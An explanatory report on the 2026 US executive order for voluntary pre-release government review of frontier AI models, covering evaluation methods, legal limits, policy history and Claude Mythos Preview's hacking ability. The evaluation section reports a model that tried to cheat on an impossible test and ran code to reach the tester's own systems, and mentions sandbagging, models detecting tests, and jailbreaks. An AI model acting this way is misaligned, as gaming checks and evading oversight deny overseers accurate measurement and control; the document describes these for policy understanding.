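# Government review of frontier AI models before release: the US executive order and its thirty-day window

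## What is a pre-release review of an AI model?

A pre-release review is a government's examination of an AI model before its developer releases it. On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which provides for a voluntary scheme of this kind in the United States. Under the order, the government invites AI developers to give federal agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", such as banks and utilities, receive them. The newest models are very good at finding flaws in software, and early access is meant to give agencies and the operators of important systems a chance to repair those flaws before attackers have similar tools.

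Agencies finished the detailed procedure in early August 2026, but on September 10 CBS News reported, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the White House had still not published it. The order itself is public, as is much about how governments test models, so the basic workings of a review are clear.

### Models, weights and access

An AI model is a computer program that has learned to do things from examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses "frontier AI" to mean particularly capable general-purpose AI, which is AI that can handle many kinds of task. A frontier model is one of the best general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that led the field two years ago no longer counts. The executive order applies to a narrower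 class called "covered frontier models", which agencies identify with a classified test of hacking ability.

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which represent how strongly the nodes of the model's network connect to one another. The weights contain what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Most leading developers keep that file private. Customers type into a website or an app, or their own software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the model runs on servers the developer controls. The developer can watch for misuse, close accounts, add filters, correct a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model.

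Other developers publish the weights for download. Researchers can study these open-weight models closely, and organisations that cannot afford to train a model can adapt one. But the developer loses the controls just described. Users can run the model offline, where nobody monitors them, and can train it to stop refusing requests. A hosting site can delete the file, but copies remain elsewhere.

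This difference matters to reviewers because a developer can still address a problem found after launch if the model runs on its own servers, but needs to catch problems in an open-weight model before publication. Reviewers also have more to test in an open-weight model, since they must consider what it could do after someone has modified it. Bengio and colleagues therefore argue that developers of open-weight models should run tests beyond those customary for closed ones.

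### Where a review can fall

Developers train a model in two main stages. Pre-training, on enormous amounts of text and other data, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then prepares the model for use, and developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. They then give access to gradually larger groups of users.

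| Stage | Who can use the model | What a government review can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The team building it | The plan for further training and safeguards, though the model itself is still changing |
| Internal use | The developer's staff | The safeguards, the date of release and the choice of first users |
| Selected partners | Outside organisations that the developer admits | The terms and timing of public release |
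| Public release | Any customer, or anyone at all if the weights are downloadable | Access and safeguards on the developer's servers; very little for downloaded copies |
| Later updates | Existing users, with a changed product | The new version, if reviewers test it again |

The American window falls between a model's internal use and its release to partners. News reports often describe it as a month before public release, as O'Brien (2026) did for the Associated Press in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting of top AI models*. Under the order, however, the thirty days run up to the release to partners, so the public may wait longer.

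Limited release to partners predates the order. In April 2026 Anthropic, a leading American developer, announced its Claude Mythos model and gave it only to a small group that included technology companies and banks. O'Brien reported that on the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic said it had added another 150 organisations.

Problems can also appear before any outsider has access. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a case involving a model trained to work on hard problems for long stretches. A small group inside the company had been using the model and saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. A government review that begins just before the partner stage can use such findings if the developer shares them, but it comes too late to prevent harm during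 internal use.

The stages are also less distinct than they appear in the table. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, blur the usual stages, and that tests before deployment are not enough to predict how agents will behave in use. An agent's abilities depend partly on the tools and surrounding software that a developer or customer connects to it, and these can change long after the review ends. Some testing arrangements therefore continue after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed, before the order was issued, to give a federal standards agency access to major new models both before and after release.

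### Why finding software flaws is dual-use

A technology is dual-use if it can be used for both peaceful and hostile purposes. The Congressional Research Service compares how the order treats advanced AI to how the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, treats sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics. In software, the two uses are unusually similar because defenders and attackers start by doing the same work.

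An AI model that can find flaws in software can help people repair them or exploit them. Suppose the program that hospital staff use to log in from home contains a mistake that lets a request written in a certain way open the system without a password. If the company that makes the program does not know about the mistake, security specialists call it a zero-day vulnerability, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Someone then gives the code to an AI model, asks it to look for weaknesses, and the model finds the mistake. An employee of the maker would use that finding to repair the program, while a criminal could use it to get into the patient records without the hospital having any reason to suspect it.

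Which of the two outcomes happens depends mostly on time. The attacker can act as soon as the flaw is found, while the maker has to confirm it, write a patch and get every hospital to install it. Giving defenders a head start is meant to make up for that disadvantage.

Both uses have already occurred. In a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one AI system working on its own found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and the competing systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the effort in a break-in. Bengio and colleagues, who describe both cases, leave open whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. They point out that broad restrictions could weaken defence because attackers and defenders use many of the same methods.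 Unlike attackers, defenders of critical systems also need assurance that a tool is reliable before they adopt it. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, which makes the question more important for both sides but does not answer it.

### What a reviewer can test

An evaluation is a structured test of a model. It can measure what the model can do (its capability), how well the protections around it hold (its safeguards), or what it does when someone gives it a task (its conduct). A model can do well on one and badly on another, and each needs a different test set-up.

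To test capability, reviewers give the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and record how far it gets. Success is strong evidence of a capability, but failure may only mean that the testers didn't bring out what the model can do. Trying to bring it out is called elicitation, and it involves giving the model better instructions, more computing time, and extra software that lets it use tools and keep track of a long job. Elicitation can change the results considerably. Bengio and colleagues cite reports that outside testers using such software found greater hacking ability in some models than tests before deployment had measured. Tests sometimes overstate a model's ability too, for instance when it has seen the questions during training.

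Refusals can also conceal what a model is able to do. If a model refuses to attack a practice network, testers can't tell whether it would have succeeded. Developers therefore give some government testers versions with weaker safeguards. In May 2026, The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported this practice at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre. CAISI had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

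To test safeguards, by contrast, reviewers need a version as close as possible to the product that users will get. Safeguards include training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, filters that check questions and answers, and checks on who holds an account. Testers try to get past them. A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that makes a model produce what its safeguards should have blocked, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of forbidden request. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, has measured how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that this time had risen from minutes to hours, but that every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way. Hours of expert work will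 put off a casual user, but a state or a well-organised criminal group can easily spend that long.

Conduct is the least familiar of these subjects of review. The usual term is alignment, the degree to which a model uses its abilities as people intend. A model can misbehave without a malicious user. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a test of hacking skill that was impossible to solve because of a set-up error. The model kept trying to cheat, and in the process ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's own systems. A score for skill would not have revealed this fault in its behaviour.

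Such behaviour is hard to test deliberately. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a model that behaves well in a test may not behave well after release. A model might also perform below its ability during a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and its measured capability would then be too low.

British testers examine cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025). The American order is narrower as written. Cyber capability alone determines which models it covers, and the text does not specify whether agencies will also examine a model's safeguards or behaviour once they have access.

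Developers test their models whether or not a government does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to estimating, before deployment, the likelihood and severity of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. A government can add a second opinion from people who do not profit from the launch. It can also draw on secret information, and CAISI's newer agreements allow testing in classified settings.

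### What an executive order can and cannot do

In the United States, the government's right to demand an AI model for testing depends on law. An executive order is a written directive from the President, usually to the officials who work under him, and is not a statute. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a guide for members of Congress, explains that an order has legal force only if it draws on a power that the Constitution gives the President or that Congress has delegated to him. The President can tell the National Security Agency to devise a test for AI models, but he cannot create a new duty for private companies to submit to it merely by signing an order.

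The leading case arose in 1952, during the Korean War, when President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills so that a strike would not halt production. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised the seizure. In a separate opinion that courts still use, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. He placed Truman's seizure in the last category because Congress had already set out other ways to handle such disputes.

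An executive order can bind companies when Congress has given the President that power by statute. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the President require firms to prioritise contracts needed for national defence. Trump relied on it in April 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, for an order meant to keep meat and poultry plants running.

Section 3 of Order 14409, which sets up the review, names no statute that would make it compulsory. The section gives instructions to agencies and makes only voluntary requests of developers. It also rules out any reading that would authorise a compulsory licence or advance clearance for new models. Congress would ordinarily have to pass a law to make review a general duty. When the Congressional Research Service described the order in July 2026, bills to require testing before release were still proposals.

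A President can revoke a predecessor's executive order. On the day he returned to office in January 2025, Trump rescinded an order on AI safety that Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. This ended a requirement that companies submit their safety tests to the government, which Trump had called overly burdensome, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. Order 14409 is just as easy to revoke. While it is in force, a developer that declines to take part does not violate it, although agencies keep any powers they have under other laws.

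## Why did the US government decide to look at models before release?

In January 2025, Trump rescinded the Biden order that had placed a legal duty on AI developers. Less than seventeen months later, he signed his own order on government examination of new models. Federal testers had been working with some developers since 2024, but the main cause of the change was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of the Mythos model.

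### The reporting duty of 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on October 30, 2023. Relying on the Defense Production Act, the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as large models, trained on broad data, that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception.

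Until the Secretary set other technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, but it measures the size of the training run and is a weak guide to what the finished model can do.

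Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights and how those weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, companies had to include any results they already had on biological weapons, software flaws and a model's ability to copy itself.

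This duty did not require a company to hand over the model or delay its release. Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, described the plans the Trump administration was considering in May 2026 as broadly similar to Biden's. The two administrations' orders turned out quite different on this point. Biden's order required companies to report on their models, while Order 14409 asks companies for access to the models themselves but does not require them to do anything.

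### Testing by agreement

The government gained access to models through separate agreements with developers. After Biden's order, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda provided for access to major new models before and after public release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. NIST did not announce a fixed testing period or a right to delay a release.

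This arrangement outlasted Biden's order. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety", but it continued to test models.

In other respects the new administration moved firmly away from oversight. Three days into his term, Trump signed a new order on AI with David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, beside him. When Trump asked whether it would take the country to the forefront, Sacks replied, "We got to win," according to The Information. Weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that building, not "hand-wringing about safety," would win the future. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) traces the same approach through the AI Action Plan of July 2025 and another executive order that December.

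### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on April 7, 2026. Its skill at breaking into computers came from broader improvements in writing code, reasoning and working without supervision, not from training specifically for it.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model. Researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave the model a short instruction to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. Many copies worked at once on different files, starting with those that looked most likely to contain mistakes. Another copy then filtered out the trivial reports.

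In a few weeks the researchers found thousands of flaws they considered serious, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The exact number of serious flaws was uncertain because human experts had checked only some of the reports. The experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports they checked.

Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe involve memory safety, meaning that a program reads or writes computer memory it should not touch. The oldest flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When two computers exchange data, the receiver acknowledges which ranges of data have arrived. OpenBSD checked whether the end of a range was plausible but did not check the start. An attacker could send a starting number about two billion places away from the real one. This made the system's arithmetic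 overflow, and it treated the number as both too low and too high. OpenBSD then tried to write to an invalid memory address, and the machine crashed. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

Another flaw, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, which many services use to process video. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack, so it was not among the most dangerous. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

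To attack a system through a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something harmful. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already good at finding flaws but very poor at writing exploits. When researchers gave it flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages, it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning.

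*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names this ability as a primary reason for restricting Mythos Preview. Another was the slow pace of repairs. When Anthropic announced the model, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found, partly because people had to check the reports before sending them on. Anthropic expected such models to help defenders more in the long run, but thought attackers could gain more at first if developers released them carelessly. It therefore gave Mythos Preview to selected companies and maintainers of important software, and said it would not make that version generally available. It wanted better safeguards before offering models of similar ability to everyone.

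### How officials reacted

Financial officials acted first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the model, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*. Bessent also took his concerns to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who did not usually deal with AI policy. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) credits her with helping to reopen contact with Anthropic.

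Contact had broken down over a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to give the military unrestricted use of its technology, and the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk", effectively blacklisting it. Anthropic was challenging that decision in court when it announced Mythos Preview. By late April the White House was preparing guidance to let agencies use new Anthropic models anyway, as Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

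The White House also began to influence who could use the model. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, cites press reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access, citing national security. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, according to tests by OpenAI and UK AISI, but the White House did not examine OpenAI's expansion of its access programme in the same way. Kahn calls this an ad hoc licensing process for one model. By May, the government was already intervening in releases, and an executive order could set out a regular procedure.

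Mythos explains only part of the activity in Washington. The White House cyber office had been discussing a separate framework, under which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local government. One of two sources in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said this work had begun before Mythos came out.

On May 5 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives only the terms common to CAISI's agreements with frontier developers. The agreements cover evaluation before public release, assessment afterwards and research. Experts from other agencies can take part in the tests, and information sharing is meant to lead to voluntary product improvements. CAISI had renegotiated its earlier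 partnerships to match the new administration's priorities. In 2024 NIST presented its agreements as safety research, but it described the new ones as national security testing.

Days later the announcement disappeared from NIST's website. CAISI staff were told to remove it but not why, according to a source in Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

### From a proposed requirement to a voluntary draft

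On May 4, The New York Times reported that the administration was considering mandatory government oversight of AI models before release. Citizen Digital's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026), which carried the AFP news agency's account, said the plan included a working group of technology executives and officials. Some officials preferred giving the government first access to models but no power to block their release.

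Two days later Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said on television that developers should release future models only after they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug", as quoted by Goldman. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States, so the comparison implied that developers would need a licence to release a model. Wiles and Sacks both played down the remark, and Hassett later said that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs".

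An earlier draft of the order would have made access compulsory, according to sources in The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*. Some officials had wanted to make review a condition of government contracts, which would have pressured developers without a general licensing rule. By the time of that report, the draft contained only a voluntary process. Accounts of the compulsory version depend on unnamed sources, so it is unclear how close it came to adoption.

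### Who wanted what

Officials disagreed about how much control the government should have. Politico's reporting divided them into three camps, which LaCasse summarises in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*.

Sacks was among those who wanted the lightest rules. He had left his White House post in March but still advised the President from outside. He believed the United States was in a race with China and could lose it because of regulation. He also argued that checking American models missed the main danger, because Chinese developers and others would have models capable of advanced hacking within about six months. He thought the government should use that time to strengthen its systems.

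Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy Emil Michael wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos. They too were worried about China, but TechCentral.ie reports that they feared rivals would misuse the technology. Which side is right depends partly on how quickly rivals can build equivalent models. Restricting American models gains little beyond time for repairs if rivals need only a few months, but denying them access is worth much more if they need years.

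Bessent and Wiles took a middle position, in which companies would voluntarily show the government their models before release. Agencies and banks would have time to prepare, but companies wouldn't need anyone's permission to release a model. The order Trump eventually signed is close to this proposal.

Officials also disagreed about who should do the testing. Intelligence officials said their agencies needed to evaluate models that could carry out cyberattacks. Commerce officials replied that this would discourage companies from cooperating and make other countries see the tests as a weapon, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*.

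Trump's supporters were divided as well. His former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies signed an open letter asking Trump to test and approve powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI, published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing before release. The poll warrants some caution because it comes from an advocacy group, but Kahn describes other polls that also found most Republicans were worried about AI.

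Developers were also divided. OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated support for the voluntary plan. People at leading AI companies told Axios that they wanted to get defensive tools to defenders sooner, and that working with the government could help avoid harsher measures. Times of Oman's *White House to issue an executive order on govt review* (2026), citing CNN, reported that some in the industry were asking for a window shorter than 90 days.

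### The cancelled signing

The White House gave industry representatives a draft late on May 19, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The leaked version invited developers to give the government access to models up to 90 days before wider release. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* confirms that participation was voluntary. The draft also ruled out a compulsory licence, addressing the industry's main objection in advance.

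Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday, May 21, in front of technology executives. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some guests were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) attributes the reversal largely to a call that Sacks made to Trump that morning. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning.

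Sacks had reportedly said earlier in the week that he would not oppose the voluntary plan. But according to Politico, he now told Trump that it would work as a licensing system in practice and slow down releases. He also feared that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. A clause forbidding licences only partly addresses these concerns, because a company may feel unable to refuse a government request and a future president can replace the order. The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a voluntary programme can become a model for a compulsory one, but they think the security benefit justifies the risk.

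Trump said he postponed signing the order because it "could have been a blocker", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). He also told reporters that he did not want to endanger the country's lead over China. A source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said that he "just hates regulation". It is less clear what Musk and Zuckerberg objected to. Musk's xAI had agreed to government testing only sixteen days before the planned signing, which suggests that Musk did not object to testing itself.

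The industry also had practical questions. One source asked why the Treasury would lead the work on finding and fixing software flaws when other agencies had more experience. Another question was whether a company that had given the US government a model for 90 days could share it with allied countries for their own tests during that time.

### The version Trump signed

Sacks, Trump and White House staff discussed the order again on June 1, and Trump signed it the next day without a ceremony. A source told Axios that Sacks had secured a 30-day window, voluntary participation and a scope limited to advanced models, while others were still pushing for compulsory review (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

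The leaked May draft already made participation voluntary and covered only the most capable models, so Sacks seems to have prevented a change on those two points. The notable difference between the draft and the order was the shorter window. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington research centre CSIS, interprets the shorter window as a probable compromise between officials worried about security and those who feared that rules would harm innovation.

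Reducing the period from 90 days to 30 addressed the complaint about delay but did little about Sacks's other fear, that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. He still praised the signed order. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) quotes him saying that it expressly forbids a new licensing system, as the draft he had helped to stop also did. The White House similarly said, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

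### First reactions

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the developers most directly affected, welcomed the order. Anthropic called it an important step in strengthening American leadership in AI, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said it "gets the balance right". Their support is unsurprising, since both companies already shared models with CAISI and had favoured the longer window in May.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, called the order a step in the right direction and liked that it was voluntary. But he thought it was too vague about how officials would decide which models qualified and which partners received early access. He warned that officials could use this discretion against companies that had quarrelled with the administration. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic earlier in the year makes this concern more credible.

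The CSIS analysts, by contrast, criticised the administration for offering so little when most Americans wanted more regulation. They doubted that the order would change much, because the main developers had already agreed to testing before release. In their view, the order mainly extends this practice to more agencies.

Security specialists had raised a different problem in early May, while officials were still discussing the plan. Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, told Goldman that many security risks lie inside models, where only the developers can examine them. He wanted regulators to open the models to outside scrutiny and feared the government would leave the companies to oversee themselves. Rob van der Veer, who founded an open project on AI security, thought testing could expose obvious weaknesses and encourage developers to fix them. But he advised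 organisations to design their systems assuming that a model can still fail after passing a review.

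## What does the executive order ask for, and which models does it cover?

The order applies to "covered frontier models", but the published text does not define them. Section 3 directs agencies to create a secret test of hacking ability and to choose the level at which a model counts as covered.

### How a model becomes covered

Section 3 gave three departments 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to set up the review. They are the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA gathers electronic intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, while CISA helps defend civilian networks. The departments must also consult White House advisers and NIST, the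 standards agency.

The first task was to "develop and maintain" a classified benchmarking process. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. The tasks are secret, but Anthropic's Firefox test illustrates how a benchmark can separate models. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in that test, and its predecessor produced two. If agencies used the test and set the threshold at 50 exploits (a figure invented for this example), the order would cover Mythos Preview but not its predecessor.

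Because agencies have to maintain the benchmark, they can change the tasks or move the threshold as models improve. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out that classification may also let the government widen or narrow its review without telling or consulting the public.

The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy at the White House), the President's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War. The order is somewhat unclear about what the NSA director determines. The sentence about the determination immediately follows a clause about setting the threshold, but someone must also decide whether a particular model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as giving the NSA director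 both decisions.

Agencies are supposed to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The White House fact sheet issued with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes the benchmark as one "against which industry may assess their models", which suggests that companies might run some of the tests themselves. The NSA director makes the decision, so a company could use its own results only to predict it.

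### What a developer can do, and what protects its secrets

The second task was to design a voluntary framework together with AI developers. Under section 3(b), it has to let a developer do three things:

- **Ask whether a model is covered.** The developer can approach the government while the model is still under development, so it does not have to wait for a finished product.
- **Give the government access.** This lasts for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, and the first to receive the model.
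- **Help choose the partners.** The developer and the government together select the organisations that get early access. The order gives the purpose of this, which is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cyber security of critical infrastructure, but no criteria for choosing anyone.

Because an unreleased frontier model is among a developer's most valuable secrets, the order makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, non-disclosure, cyber security, insider risk, intellectual property and how the government uses the model. The insider-risk requirements protect the model from people who already have access to it.

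The order leaves the content of all these requirements to the framework. For example, it does not settle whether an intelligence agency could use a submitted model in its own operations during the 30 days. A developer would want to know this before submitting a model that is very good at breaking into computers.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. This clause limits only section 3, however, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer that thought the NSA had wrongly designated its model could not rely on the order itself to challenge the decision in court.

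### The rest of the order

The review takes up only one section of the order. Most of the other instructions are about defending computer systems, and most of the deadlines in section 2 are shorter than the one for the review.

| Deadline | Who acts | Task |
|---|---|---|
| July 2 | Committee on National Security Systems and the Department of War | Prioritise the cyber defence of national security and military systems |
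| July 2 | Department of Homeland Security, through CISA | Issue binding directives to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, and help agencies, states and local operators get security tools |
| July 2 | Treasury, consulting the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director | Form a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| July 2 | Office of Management and Budget | Find out whether existing grant programmes can fund AI that detects flaws |
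| August 1 | Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cyber security specialists |
| August 1 | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Create the benchmark and framework under section 3 |

The clearinghouse is the part most closely connected with the review. When several companies use powerful models to scan the same software, they can find the same flaws and overwhelm its maintainers with duplicate reports. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the scanning, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which repairs are most urgent. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The White House announced the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name GOLD EAGLE, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit over the framework's secrecy.

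Under section 2, the security tools that CISA helps to provide may include covered frontier models "where appropriate", and the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible recipients. Defenders can therefore receive access to a model that agencies have designated as risky under section 3.

Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, including those who send AI agents to take data unlawfully. These prosecutions would use existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. The section creates no new offence and places no duty on developers.

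### Capability thresholds and computing thresholds

Earlier American proposals mostly identified powerful models by the amount of computing used to train them. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives the threshold as 10^26 operations in the previous federal rule, in California's SB 1047 (a bill the governor vetoed in 2024) and in the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, a tenth as much.

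To apply a computing threshold before training starts, developers commonly multiply the number of weights in the model by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26 operations

Such a model would be at the American threshold and at about ten times the European one. The developer would know this months in advance and could plan for a review. Computing on this scale also takes a lot of expensive hardware, so a small company is unlikely to cross the threshold by accident.

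But as training methods become more efficient, equally capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. Suppose a model needs 2 × 10^26 operations this year, and better methods let a developer produce an equally capable one next year with a quarter of the computing, or 5 × 10^25 operations. The new model is just as dangerous, but it falls below the American threshold while remaining above the European one. De Mooy adds that developers can arrange their training to stay under a threshold, and that fine-tuning and other post-training methods can greatly change a model's abilities with little extra computing. A threshold may also cover a very large model that turns out to be poor at the tasks that worry the government.

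A capability threshold avoids these problems by testing the ability itself. The size of Mythos Preview's training run could not have shown how many working exploits the model would write. A capability test can also identify a small, efficient model with the same skill.

The weakness is that officials can apply the threshold only to a model they can test, not to a training plan. Poor elicitation or sandbagging can also make a score too low, and a later update to the model can make it out of date. Agencies also need to keep making the benchmark harder, because once every new model gets full marks, it can no longer distinguish between them.

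The American threshold is also classified, which makes it harder for developers to plan. De Mooy argues that they should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will want to review the model. She points to export controls as a precedent. For decades the government published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance levels that triggered the rules, but kept its assessment methods secret. It could similarly publish a computing or capability threshold above which developers should contact officials, and use the classified tests to examine the models that meet it. A published threshold would still miss some small but capable models, and De Mooy also wants officials to check for important changes after training and update the criteria regularly. Even so, it would solve much of the planning problem without revealing the tests.

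### What a test of hacking ability leaves out

Section 3 names only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model's ability to help someone make a biological or chemical weapon does not count towards the threshold, and neither does its tendency to deceive people or ignore instructions.

The June order's scope is narrower than that of other American arrangements. Biden's 2023 order covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as hacking. Davis Wright Tremaine describes CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers as focused on cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The administration later used a longer list too. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page set of voluntary commitments that six AI companies signed at the White House on September 29. The companies agreed to monitor their own models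 in areas including cyber security, biosecurity and chemical threats. These commitments do not change which models the June order covers.

For general-purpose models, the gap may be smaller than it looks. These models tend to improve at many things together, so one capable enough in biology to be dangerous will probably also do well on a hacking test. Once officials have access, the order doesn't prohibit them from testing the model on biology too, but it doesn't require them to.

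Specialised models are a bigger problem. A model trained on DNA sequences may be unable to write computer code, in which case it would fall below a cyber threshold no matter how much it could help someone design a dangerous virus. Biden's order had a separate and much lower computing threshold for models of this kind, but Order 14409 has no equivalent.

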